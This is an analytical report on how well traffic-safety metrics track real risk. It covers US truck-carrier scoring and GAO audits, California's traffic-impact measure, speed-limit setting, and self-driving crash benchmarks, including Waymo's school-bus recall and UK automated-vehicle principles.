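The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) commissioned a 24-week randomised trial of feedback from a smartphone app. As Penn Medicine describes it, drivers in three groups could earn up to $100 for driving safely. One group received weekly feedback on speeding, phone use, hard braking and rapid acceleration. In another, an algorithm chose one of those behaviours for each driver to work on, and in the third, drivers chose for themselves. eDriving's *New research investigates if smartphone apps hold the key to safer drivers* reports these results for the groups that received feedback:

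| Behaviour | Change |
|---|---|
| Speeding | Down by up to 13% |
| Hard braking | Down by up to 21% |
| Rapid acceleration | Down by up to 25% |
| Handheld phone use | No change |

"Up to" means these are the largest reductions, so the typical effect was probably smaller. Drivers also knew they could earn money for a good score.

Cambridge Mobile Telematics describes a smaller comparison in which about 325 drivers received feedback after a month without it and about 370 others never received any. Feedback cut hard braking per hour by about 15%, and the reduction lasted throughout the study. Both groups were paid $50, and the drivers without feedback knew the app was monitoring them, so monitoring alone should not explain the difference. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the result is similar to the AAA trial's.

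Both studies measured the proxy. Drivers can reduce their hard braking by leaving a longer gap or by speeding through amber lights, and the count alone doesn't show which they did. The fall in speeding in the AAA trial is more reassuring, because lower speeds reduce harm directly, but speeding was also part of the score. An independent measure, such as roadside video of drivers at amber lights, could show whether they were gaming the score.

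A trial that counted crashes would answer the question better. If 5 in 100 drivers crash each year and feedback prevents a tenth of those crashes, researchers would need to follow about 28,400 drivers in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level. That is too many for most road authorities but feasible for a large insurer, which already records its customers' claims.

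## How well did the US truck-safety score pick out dangerous carriers?

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates carriers, the companies that run trucks and buses in the United States. It cannot visit them all, so it decides which to warn or investigate using scores based mainly on the violations that inspectors find at the roadside. According to GAO's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014), more than 531,000 carriers were active in 2012, and officials completed about 20,000 investigations that year.

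GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It has twice compared the government's rankings with the crashes that followed.

### SafeStat and the 2007 audit

From 1997 to 2010 the government ranked carriers with a program called SafeStat, which scored them on crashes, drivers, vehicles and safety management. It added the four scores together using weights that experts had chosen, with the crash score doubled and the driver score multiplied by 1.5.

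In 2007 GAO kept the four areas but set their weights with a negative binomial regression on past crashes. Over the next 18 months, the carriers selected with the regression had a crash rate about 9% higher than those selected with SafeStat, and almost twice as many crashes in total. If both lists had about the same number of carriers, those on the regression list must have been much larger, because a 9% higher crash rate would explain only a small part of the difference in total crashes. The same pattern appeared in GAO's second audit.

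### From a violation to a warning letter

The Safety Measurement System (SMS) replaced SafeStat in 2010. It scores carriers in seven categories: unsafe driving, crashes, hours of service (the limits on how long drivers may work), vehicle maintenance, drugs and alcohol, hazardous materials, and driver fitness. FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) sets out the calculation, which the agency repeats every month. For unsafe driving, it works like this:

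1. The program collects the carrier's violations from the past 24 months of inspections. A violation counts even if the officer didn't issue a ticket, unless a court later dismissed the charge.
2. Each violation gets a severity weight from 1 to 10. The weights from one inspection can add up to at most 30.
3. The program multiplies each weight by 3 if the violation is less than six months old, by 2 if it is six to 12 months old, and by 1 if it is older.
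4. It divides the total by the carrier's exposure, which is its average number of vehicles times a "utilisation factor" for vehicles that cover many miles.
5. It sets aside carriers with fewer than three inspections that found an unsafe-driving violation. It puts the rest into peer groups by type of fleet and number of such inspections.
6. Within each group, it ranks the carriers and gives each a percentile from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst.
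7. A carrier at or above a threshold gets an alert, which can lead to a warning letter or an investigation. The threshold is 65 for most carriers, 60 for those carrying hazardous materials and 50 for passenger carriers.

Steps 1 to 4 amount to:

score = sum of (severity × time weight) ÷ (average vehicles × utilisation factor)

A clean inspection doesn't change a carrier's score in the unsafe-driving category, but it lowers the score in most other categories, which measure exposure by the number of inspections. Carriers can also get an alert without a high percentile if an investigation in the past year found certain serious violations.

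To set the severity weights, analysts first grouped similar violations and used regressions to estimate how closely each group was associated with drivers' crashes. Enforcement staff then used their judgement to adjust the weights for how bad the resulting crashes might be.

Even the crash category does not single out deaths. It gives a weight of 2 to crashes that kill someone or send someone to hospital, and a weight of 1 to crashes that only require a tow truck.

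### One truck and a parking violation

Suppose a carrier has a single articulated truck that covers 100,000 miles a year. For that mileage the utilisation factor is 1 + (100,000 − 80,000) ÷ 133,333, or 1.15. Inspectors have recorded three unsafe-driving violations:

| When | Violation | Severity × time weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months ago | Speeding by 6–10 mph | 4 × 1 | 4 |
| 8 months ago | No seat belt | 7 × 2 | 14 |
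| Last week | Unlawful parking | 1 × 3 | 3 |

Before last week the carrier had 18 points and a score of 15.7, but no percentile, because only two inspections had found a violation. The parking violation makes it three and raises the score to 18.3, so the program now ranks the carrier against others with three to eight such inspections, some of which have 20 trucks or more. A 20-truck carrier with the same three violations and the same mileage per truck would score 0.9. To score 18.3, the larger carrier would need eight inspections in the past six months averaging 17.5 severity points each.

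The one-truck carrier will therefore almost certainly get an alert. GAO found that 96% of the one-vehicle carriers with an unsafe-driving score were above the threshold. It used a similar example to show that one more violation, however minor, can move a carrier from "insufficient information" to "prioritized for intervention". If inspectors find nothing else, the speeding violation will drop out of the record in nine months, and the carrier will once again have no percentile.

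Peer groups can also produce odd results in the hours-of-service category. Among scored carriers with 9 or 10 inspections, 53% were above the threshold, compared with 64% of those with 11 or 12, who belong to the next group. A carrier could have a clean eleventh inspection and still move to a worse percentile, because its new peers tend to have lower violation rates.

### The 2014 audit

In its second audit, GAO properly tested whether the scores predicted crashes. It rebuilt the scores for nearly 315,000 carriers from two years of records, up to December 2009, and counted the carriers' crashes over the following 18 months.

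GAO looked especially at the carriers that the agency would have called high risk. These had a percentile of at least 85 for unsafe driving, hours of service or crashes, plus an alert in another category, or else had alerts in at least four categories. It then tried an alternative that dropped the peer groups and scored only carriers with at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles, depending on the category. The last row of this table follows from the two rows above it and the number of carriers:

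| | Agency's method | GAO's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers flagged as high risk | 7,201 | 6,007 |
| Share that crashed in the next 18 months | 39.0% | 67.1% |
| Their crashes | 12,624 | 22,961 |
| Crashes per 100 vehicles | 8.38 | 8.25 |
| Average vehicles per carrier | 21 | 46 |

The carriers that the agency's method labeled high-risk had about 2.5 times as many crashes per vehicle as the study's carriers overall, which had 3.4 crashes per 100 vehicles. But more than 4,000 of the high-risk carriers did not crash at all, and GAO argued that investigating them would waste effort that could go to carriers with many crashes.

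The gap between 39% and 67% mostly reflects the size of the carriers, so it isn't strong evidence for the alternative. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, a one-truck carrier with the high-risk group's crash rate has only an 8% chance of a crash in 18 months, while a 20-truck carrier with average risk has a 49% chance. Judging a method by the share of flagged carriers that crash therefore favours methods that flag large, ordinary carriers over small, dangerous ones. Per vehicle, the carriers that the alternative flagged were no more dangerous than those the agency flagged.

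The alternative may still make better use of the money spent on investigations. The carriers it rated high-risk averaged 3.8 crashes each, compared with 1.8 for the agency's. If an investigation costs the same at any carrier and prevents the same percentage of crashes, each investigation would prevent about twice as many crashes under the alternative. If the cost rises in proportion to the carrier's number of vehicles, the advantage disappears.

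The stricter standard also leaves more carriers unscored. The agency's method gave at least one score to 28% of carriers, which went on to have 86% of the crashes. The alternative scored 14% of carriers, which had 78% of the crashes. Dividing crashes by vehicles gives a rate of 2.0 per 100 vehicles for the carriers that the agency's method could not score, and 3.1 for those that the alternative could not. GAO acknowledged this trade-off and offered the alternative as an illustration, not a design for the agency to adopt.

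### Seven categories, two pointing the wrong way

GAO also compared crashes per 100 vehicles for carriers above and below the threshold in each category:

| Category | Agency's method: above | Below | GAO's alternative: above | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe driving | 7.1 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Crashes | 7.2 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Hours of service | 6.6 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 5.6 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
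| Hazardous materials | 5.5 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Drugs and alcohol | 3.2 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Driver fitness | 2.9 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 4.1 |

Under the agency's method, carriers with alerts for drugs and alcohol or for driver fitness crashed less than carriers without them. Under the stricter standard, carriers with drug and alcohol alerts crashed more, which suggests that sparse data had caused the earlier result. The stricter standard didn't help with driver fitness, a category that includes missing licences, medical certificates and personnel files. Rules requiring these documents may be worth enforcing for other reasons, but a high driver-fitness percentile was a poor predictor of crashes.

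The first problem is that carriers rarely break most of the individual rules. GAO examined about 750 rules, and for each of 593, fewer than 1% of carriers had a violation. Only two rules had enough data to show a substantial and reliable link with crashes in every test, so most of the severity weights rest on grouped data or expert opinion.

Exposure is uncertain too. More than half of the carriers had not reported their mileage, and the available figures come largely from the carriers themselves, which have a reason to exaggerate. Under the current rules, a carrier with small trucks that reported 60,000 miles per truck instead of 20,000 would cut its unsafe-driving score by two-thirds.

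### The agency's reply

The Department of Transportation, which includes FMCSA, told GAO it had "significant and substantive disagreements" with parts of the analysis. After a meeting in January 2014, GAO clarified that it was asking for a formal study of the score's limitations, not prescribing specific changes. The department agreed to consider the recommendations.

The agency replied that it would expect a high rate of alerts among small carriers. A carrier with one truck gets a score only after several inspections have found violations, so it has shown repeated risky behaviour despite having few chances to be caught.

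This is partly right, but chance also plays a part. About 40% of the carriers in the audit, or 126,000, had one vehicle. Suppose these carriers were all equally safe, each averaging one inspection with an unsafe-driving violation every four years. About 1,800 of them would still have three or more such inspections in two years by chance. In reality, some drivers are worse than others, so many of the flagged carriers would be truly risky, but their scores would exaggerate the risk. Empirical Bayes estimates would correct for this.

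FMCSA also cites its own test from January 2014, in which carriers with at least one alert went on to have a crash rate 79% higher than active carriers without any. This is consistent with the audit, which found that flagged carriers crashed more as a group. But GAO was examining how often a flag on an individual carrier was right, which FMCSA's comparison of group averages doesn't measure.

How much the second question matters depends on how people use the score. A mistaken warning letter does little harm. But GAO found that the Department of Defense had included the scores in its criteria for choosing carriers of hazardous munitions, and industry groups said that insurers and shippers also used them. Under a 2015 law, the agency removed freight carriers' percentiles from its public website.

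### The National Academies' model

The same law ordered a review by the National Academies, which published *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* in 2017. The report judged the system sound in concept but weak in its details, such as the basis for the severity weights. It recommended that the agency develop an item response model and, if that worked well, use it instead.

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Here the "questions" are the rules that inspectors check, and the model estimates an unobserved trait of the carrier, which the review called its safety culture. In a common version:

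chance of a violation = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is how poor the carrier's safety culture is, b is the level at which the violation becomes as likely as not, and a is how sharply the violation separates good carriers from bad ones.

Suppose a broken lamp has a = 0.3 and b = 1, and a falsified logbook has a = 2 and b = 2. Inspectors would find a broken lamp in 43% of inspections of an average carrier (θ = 0) and 57% of inspections of a careless one (θ = 2). They would find a falsified logbook in 2% of inspections of the average carrier and 50% of inspections of the careless one. The falsified logbook is therefore much stronger evidence of carelessness. The model estimates this difference from the data, so experts don't have to set the weights. It also gives a margin of error for each carrier, which would be wide for a carrier with three inspections.

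A model fitted only to violations is based on which violations tend to occur together, not on which ones precede crashes. It could therefore measure a carrier's attitude to rules precisely and still predict crashes badly.

FMCSA's *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) says the agency rejected the model because it was complex and could not accurately identify carriers for intervention. Inaccuracy would be reason enough to reject it if the agency's tests were sound. How much the complexity matters depends on how important it is for carriers to understand their own scores. The American Trucking Associations, a trade group, said it was important to be able to explain the method to drivers and carriers. The Truck Safety Coalition, a campaign group, wanted the agency to run the model alongside the existing system, which would have let outsiders compare the two.

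### The 2024 revision

The agency's work on the model led to a simpler revision, which it announced in November 2024. The revision merges 959 violations into 116 groups, although FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* (2026) gives the original number as 973. The agency wants a brake fault to count the same whether an inspector records it under one code or three.

FMCSA is also replacing the 1-to-10 violation weights with weights of 1 or 2. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, violations that put a driver or vehicle out of service get a 2, as do unsafe-driving violations serious enough to disqualify a driver. All others get a 1. FMCSA found that the specific weight given to each violation mattered less than whether the violation had occurred.

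Several trade groups objected that the new scale would hardly distinguish minor violations from serious ones. For example, the one-truck carrier's three violations would all have a weight of 1. If the time weights stayed the same, the parking violation would contribute three of the carrier's six points, compared with three of 21 under the current weights.

Other changes respond more directly to the problems that GAO found:

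- Percentiles that adjust gradually to the amount of data replace the peer groups, so a carrier no longer jumps when it crosses from one group to the next.
- Drug and alcohol violations, which were too rare to identify risky carriers by themselves, move into the unsafe-driving category.
- Thresholds depend more closely on each category's relation to crash rates. For driver fitness and hazardous materials, a carrier has to be worse than 90% of its peers to get an alert.

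None of the announced changes raises the minimum number of inspections, the step that made the biggest difference in GAO's alternative. The revision also does not adjust for differences between states, some of which inspect and cite trucks far more than others. The agency tested such an adjustment and concluded that it would not help identify high-risk carriers.

The agency expects the new method to flag 3% more carriers. The flagged carriers as a group would have 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, which is 55% more than the national rate of 5.00 and 10% more than the rate for carriers flagged now, implying a current rate of about 7.1. When the agency tested the new, simpler weights, the flagged carriers had a rate of 6.95. If the 7.1 and 6.95 cover the same data, the simpler weights slightly worsened the ranking and the improvement came from the other changes.

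The agency first proposed to call its seven groups "safety categories". After industry comments, it chose "compliance categories", which it described as simpler and more relatable. It still insisted that its analysis showed a strong relationship between each category and safety. The new name is also more accurate, because inspectors record whether a carrier complies with rules, and GAO's results for driver fitness show that compliance and safety can diverge.

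The 2024 notice left the revision's launch date to a later announcement. In 2026, FleetOwner described the revision as still pending, and FMCSA's methodology document of June 2026 still has the old categories, the weights from 1 to 10 and the peer groups. The revision was therefore not in force by the middle of 2026, and there is no sign of a launch since.

Carriers can ask the states to correct inspection and crash records, and FreightWaves' *FMCSA balancing the scales for fleets challenging bad Safer data* (2026) reports more than 71,000 such requests in 2024. The Trucker's *FMCSA* reports that by October 2026 every state had adopted a separate reform, a three-stage review in which the officer who wrote the original report can no longer reject a correction alone. This should make the scores more accurate, though carriers with time to contest errors will benefit more than those without it.

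### Testing the warning letters

All of these tests compare the crash rates of carriers with high and low scores. They show that the system identifies carriers that are more dangerous as a group, works better in some categories than in others, and is unreliable for any one small carrier. They don't show whether a warning letter or an investigation prevents crashes, which is a question of intervention-level validity.

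The number of interventions rose from about 16,000 in 2007 to 44,000 in 2012, mostly because the agency began sending letters. A carrier might respond to a letter by training its drivers, or by contesting its violations and reporting a higher mileage. Either response would improve its percentile. Comparing crashes before and after the letters would not show whether the letters made carriers safer, because carriers selected for unusually bad records tend to improve anyway (regression to the mean).

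The agency could find out by delaying some letters at random. Suppose that flagged carriers average one crash each over 18 months and that a letter prevents a tenth of those crashes. If the crashes followed a Poisson distribution, about 1,500 carriers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A real trial would need several times as many, because a few large carriers have many of the crashes. But the agency sent 24,126 letters in 2012, so it would have enough carriers within a year or so.

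## Where else in transport did a change of metric change the decision?

FMCSA kept its truck score and revised the formula. In three other areas of transport, officials or companies replaced the main measure or reduced its role, which could change the decision about the same project, road or vehicle.

### Two housing projects in California

Public bodies in California must study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. If an effect could be significant, the developer may have to pay for a full environmental impact report or change the plans. For decades, most cities judged the effect on traffic by "level of service", a grade from A to F for how long drivers are delayed. At a junction with traffic lights, an average delay of up to 10 seconds per vehicle earns an A, 35 to 55 seconds a D and more than 80 seconds an F. State law never required this measure, according to the *Guide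 to SB 743* (2021) from ITE, a body of transport engineers.

In 2013 California passed Senate Bill 743, which led it to replace delay with vehicle-miles travelled, the amount of driving a project generates. Caltrans' *Transportation Impacts Analysis under CEQA for Projects on the State Highway System* (2020) describes the aim as balancing congestion control with the goals of building within existing towns, getting people to walk and cycle, and cutting greenhouse gases. The new rule was approved in December 2018 and became compulsory statewide in July 2020.

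Suppose a developer could house 500 people either in flats beside a station or in houses at the edge of town. Under the old test, the city accepts a grade of D or better. Under the new one, residents must drive at least 15% less than the regional average of 20 miles a day, so the limit is 17 miles. (The state's guidance recommends the 15%.)

| | Flats by the station | Houses at the edge of town |
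|---|---|---|
| Delay at the nearest junction, before and after | 54 s, 57 s | 12 s, 16 s |
| Grade afterwards | E | B |
| **Old test** | **Fail** | **Pass** |
| Driving per resident per day | 12 miles | 28 miles |
| **New test** | **Pass** | **Fail** |

The flats fail the old test because they add three seconds of delay, although people who already drive through the junction cause nearly all of the wait. The houses add more delay but pass because their junction is almost empty. Their residents drive a total of 14,000 miles a day, compared with 6,000 for the flats, but the extra driving is spread over so many junctions that it may not change the grade of any of them.

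The old test also influenced developers, who could pass it by building fewer homes or paying to widen the junction. Two extra 12-foot lanes would add about seven seconds to a pedestrian's crossing time.

Many projects now skip the calculation. Fehr & Peers' *Evaluating Transportation Impacts in CEQA* (2020) explains that the state's advice, which agencies don't have to follow, lets them presume that a project will pass if it is in an area where people drive little or is a shop serving local people.

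Delay is still worth measuring. Residents experience it every day, it holds up buses too, and anyone can check it with a stopwatch, whereas the distance future residents will drive has to be estimated with a model. The City of Petaluma (2021) describes the change as a shift from delays on local roads to regional traffic and greenhouse gases. People living near the new flats would therefore face longer queues, while most of the benefit would go to people elsewhere. Cities can still study delay outside the environmental review.

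The new measure also caused a dispute between urban and rural areas. The City of Los Altos notes that, depending on how it was calculated, the measure could have forced a full report for almost any rural project, because people there live further apart. The state solved this by letting each agency set its own limit. In one example, rural homes whose residents drive 30 miles a day would exceed the regional limit of 17 miles. If the agency instead compared them with a rural average of 36 miles, the limit would be 30.6 miles and they would pass.

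The change is also less complete for roads than for buildings. According to OC Public Works, agencies can choose which metric to use for projects that add road capacity. They can still justify widening a road on the grounds that it would reduce delay, even if it attracts more driving.

Neither metric measures safety. Vehicle-miles measure exposure, so less driving should mean fewer crashes if nothing else changes. At 12 deaths per billion miles, close to the American average, the houses' extra 8,000 miles a day would cause about one death every 29 years. A dangerous crossing outside the flats could easily cause more deaths than that. ITE notes that agencies may still study safety separately.

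The early case studies cannot show whether the new test has reduced driving or injuries. Urban Sustainability Accelerator's *Empire Lakes Mixed-Use Project* (2020), for example, applied it to a development in Rancho Cucamonga six months before the test became compulsory. A proper evaluation would compare projects built before and after the change, including their residents' mileage and the number of crashes nearby. It would also need to account for a 2025 law that exempts much urban housing from environmental review.

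### The speed most drivers choose

American engineers have long set many speed limits near the 85th-percentile speed, the speed that 85% of drivers do not exceed in free-flowing traffic. California's manual, as quoted by Caltrans (2023), describes this speed as one standard deviation above the average and the upper limit of what is reasonable. If speeds on a street average 36 mph with a standard deviation of 5 mph, the 85th percentile is about 41 mph.

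The rule assumes that most people drive sensibly. A limit near the 85th percentile lets the police concentrate on the fastest drivers, whereas one far below the speed most people choose would make most of them offenders. The rule also makes it harder for a town to set an artificially low limit to raise money from fines. The manual argues that limits need a "rational and defensible" basis to keep the public's confidence. Supporters could also point to David Solomon's 1964 research on American rural highways, in which drivers who went much slower or faster than average had more crashes. But some of the slow drivers who crashed were probably turning or stopping, which weakens this evidence.

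Drivers' choices are only a proxy for a safe speed. A wide, straight road feels safe to a driver at 45 mph even if children have to cross it, and a survey of vehicle speeds doesn't account for those children. Critics quoted in Streetsblog's *Engineering Group Helps Battle High Speed Limits* (2019) say the rule gives drivers the limit they want, whether or not it is safe for that road.

Raising the limit can also raise the speed that engineers use to set the next one. Suppose the street has a limit of 35 mph and an 85th-percentile speed of 41 mph, and that drivers speed up by 2 mph for every 5 mph added to the limit. Engineers round to the nearest 5 mph:

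| | Speed limit | 85th-percentile speed |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | 35 mph | 41 mph |
| After the first increase | 40 mph | 43 mph |
| After the second increase | 45 mph | 45 mph |

The process stops at 45 mph because the limit has caught up with the drivers. Without rounding, the total increase in the limit is:

total increase = (85th-percentile speed − limit) ÷ (1 − k)

Here k is how much drivers speed up, in mph, for each 1 mph added to the limit. With k at 0.4, the initial gap of 6 mph leads to a 10 mph increase in the limit. With k at 0.2, the increase would be 7.5 mph, and rounding would stop it at the first step, so the strength of the feedback depends on how drivers respond. If the average speed on this street also rose by 4 mph, to 40 mph, Nilsson's exponent of 4 would imply about 50% more fatal accidents, though the figure may be lower on town roads.

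Streetsblog's *Feds, Advocates Talk About What's In The New MUTCD (And What Isn't)!* (2023) reports that in December 2023 the Federal Highway Administration published the first new edition of the national manual on traffic signs and signals since 2009. NACTO, an association of city transport departments, quotes the new text in *MUTCD Webinar 2 Speed Setting* (2024). On main roads through built-up areas, engineers should not use the 85th-percentile speed without also considering the manual's other factors. If drivers go well above the limit and the surroundings don't suit a higher one, engineers should consider changing the road's layout or increasing enforcement. The same advice applies where past surveys show the 85th-percentile speed rising steadily, which is the feedback in the example.

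In this manual, "should" marks guidance that engineers can depart from, while "shall" marks a requirement. Streetsblog reports that some advocates doubted engineers would make full use of their new freedom. PennDOT's *Speed Limit Policy Update* adds the median speed and the "pace" (the 10 mph band that contains the most vehicles) to Pennsylvania's survey form but keeps the old measure, the 85th percentile. ITE's *Setting Speed Limits* advises engineers to review the road when speeds are high rather than automatically raise the limit.

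Boston cut its default speed limit from 30 to 25 mph in January 2017. Researchers at IIHS compared speeds there with those in Providence, Rhode Island, and found that the odds of a vehicle exceeding 35 mph fell by 29%, while average speeds fell by only 0.3%. An authority that looked only at the average would have concluded that speeds had barely changed. The study did not measure casualties, so the review by Elvik and colleagues is better evidence that deaths fall when average speeds do.

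### Miles per takeover

Companies testing self-driving cars in California once had to report how often the safety driver took over or the software gave up control. The number of miles per takeover was a simple way to compare companies, but it was a poor measure of safety.

Suppose company A drives 100,000 miles in a busy city centre, and its safety drivers make 100 takeovers, preventing two crashes. Company B drives the same distance in quiet suburbs, and its safety drivers make 10 takeovers, preventing five crashes. B averages 10,000 miles per takeover and A averages 1,000, but without safety drivers B would have had two and a half times as many crashes as A, on easier roads.

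B could improve its figure further by telling safety drivers to wait longer before they step in, which would make its tests more dangerous. The measure also stops working when a company removes the safety driver, because nobody is left in the car to take over. The measure was still useful early in testing, when there were too few crashes to analyse. A company that kept its routes and driver instructions the same could use it to see whether its software was improving.

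### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, now has enough mileage to compare crashes directly. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences that it publishes:

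| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| An injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| An injury in a motorcycle crash | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance alone could not explain the gap. If such crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Waymo reported a 92% reduction in an earlier release, so the rise to 95% could easily be chance.

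The results are weaker for some kinds of crash. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, 48% fewer than the expected 169, and these made up nearly half of its injury crashes. The company counts crashes regardless of fault, so these figures don't show how many began with another driver hitting a Waymo.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. Its mileage is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to drive even if it had no deaths.

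Waymo must tell the federal regulator about any contact that causes damage or injury, while human drivers' crashes appear in the data only if the police file a report. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Counting every reported crash would therefore make Waymo look worse than it is compared with human drivers.

Waymo counts crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, which people are more likely to report. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that police are estimated to miss. That adjustment is open to reasonable objection because the estimate is national and the share may differ between cities, but Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers without it. The other two main results have no such adjustment, so they probably understate Waymo's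 advantage.

The serious-injury count has a different weakness. Waymo counts a crash only if a police report confirms a death or serious injury, and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If ten unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to about 78%.

Crash rates also vary with the mix of roads. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading. The company excludes motorways and weights the human rates by where its cars drive within each city. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. Even so, the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to account for all of Waymo's advantage on injury crashes.

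The benchmark also includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. Waymo reports that, in a study with the insurer Swiss Re, it had 90% fewer injury claims than newer cars and 92% fewer than all cars. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the difference. The study doesn't isolate sober, attentive drivers, and Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate their crash rate.

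Waymo, the company being judged, makes all these choices. There is some outside protection because the crash reports go to a regulator, the data are free to download, and journals have reviewed the method, as in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). An independent team could use the same data with different assumptions. Rerunning Waymo's calculation would catch arithmetic errors but not a poor choice of benchmark.

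A low crash rate per mile doesn't guarantee fewer crashes overall either, because the total also depends on what passengers would otherwise have done. At Waymo's current rate, 100 miles in one of its cars carry the injury-crash risk of about 18 miles of human driving. If those 100 miles replaced fewer than 18 miles by car, because most passengers would have taken a train or stayed at home, the number of injury crashes would rise. Waymo's argument that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to do net harm therefore uses the wrong test.

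### Passing stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars began to break this rule, according to the recall report the company filed with NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

The software included a feature to keep the car from blocking buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After the release, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it. The feature then overrode the rule that protected the bus's passengers, and the cars drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

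No collisions resulted, so the problem did not raise Waymo's crash rate. Even if one of the cars had injured a child, Waymo would have had eight pedestrian injury crashes instead of seven, compared with 93 expected, and could still have reported a 91% reduction. Waymo also combines the mileage of all its software releases, which makes a fault in one release harder to see.

Waymo's own monitoring identified the first known case, on 22 September, but the public evidence came from outside the company. An Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo passing a school bus (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*). Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation in October (NHTSA, 2025, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras, had documented 19 violations by the time Topka, a NHTSA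 official, sent the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). The district wanted Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school.

Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November and said its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made updates. In December the company recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

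A case on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. A count of takeovers could have missed this human error because, under a narrow definition, nobody had taken over the driving.

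Five human drivers passed the same bus, which supports Waymo's point that human drivers are a low standard here. But a count of 19 violations cannot show whether Waymo or human drivers are worse. A fair comparison needs the rate of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus.

Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Citations are another proxy, and the recall filing lists only 12 up to 14 November 2025, while Austin's schools alone had documented 19 violations by 24 November. School holidays also leave fewer buses for a car to pass illegally. The number of encounters with school buses since March, and the share in which the cars stayed stopped,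 would be better evidence.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has set a higher safety standard for self-driving vehicles than the average driver meets. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer with them than without them. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" comes from existing law, which uses it to judge human driving.

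These aims need different measurements. Suppose a fleet has 30% fewer crashes per mile than average drivers, but careful and competent drivers have 50% fewer. Replacing average drivers with the fleet would make the roads safer, but the fleet would fail the first test. Since nobody records how far careful drivers travel, the government cannot look up their crash rate.

The department's draft, published for consultation on 17 June 2026, instead describes how such a driver behaves. The Department for Transport's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* lists five themes: controlling the vehicle, noticing and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. The department developed ten principles from these themes. Ministers will use the principles to decide whether to authorise a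 vehicle and to assess the whole fleet every year, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*.

Two of the principles address problems with average crash rates. One is that vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing risk to any group of road users. The other, quoted in National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*, requires comparisons with human drivers to use similar places and circumstances and to be sufficiently representative of Great Britain. Waymo's results from Phoenix alone would therefore not be enough, especially since British roads have fewer deaths per mile than American ones.

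The principles still need to be turned into measures. An assessor could measure "obey traffic laws" as the share of encounters with a school crossing patrol where the car stops and waits. About 3,000 encounters without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the car fails less than once in 1,000. Someone would still have to decide whether a careful and competent driver fails that rarely. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the technology trade body techUK, supports basing the principles on behaviour instead of numerical targets, and asks for assessors to judge behaviour proportionately and in context. That would avoid failing a car for crossing a white line to give a cyclist more room, but it would also rely more on each assessor's judgement, so two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same car.

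Clinch and Chamberlayne object in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that the draft doesn't expressly cover data collection or monitoring. Other parts of the Act give the government powers to monitor safety data. techUK expects the remaining consultation on the wider rules around the turn of the year, and Parliament must also approve the final principles. If the rules don't require companies to record how often their cars meet a crossing patrol, the government could count complaints but not calculate a failure rate.

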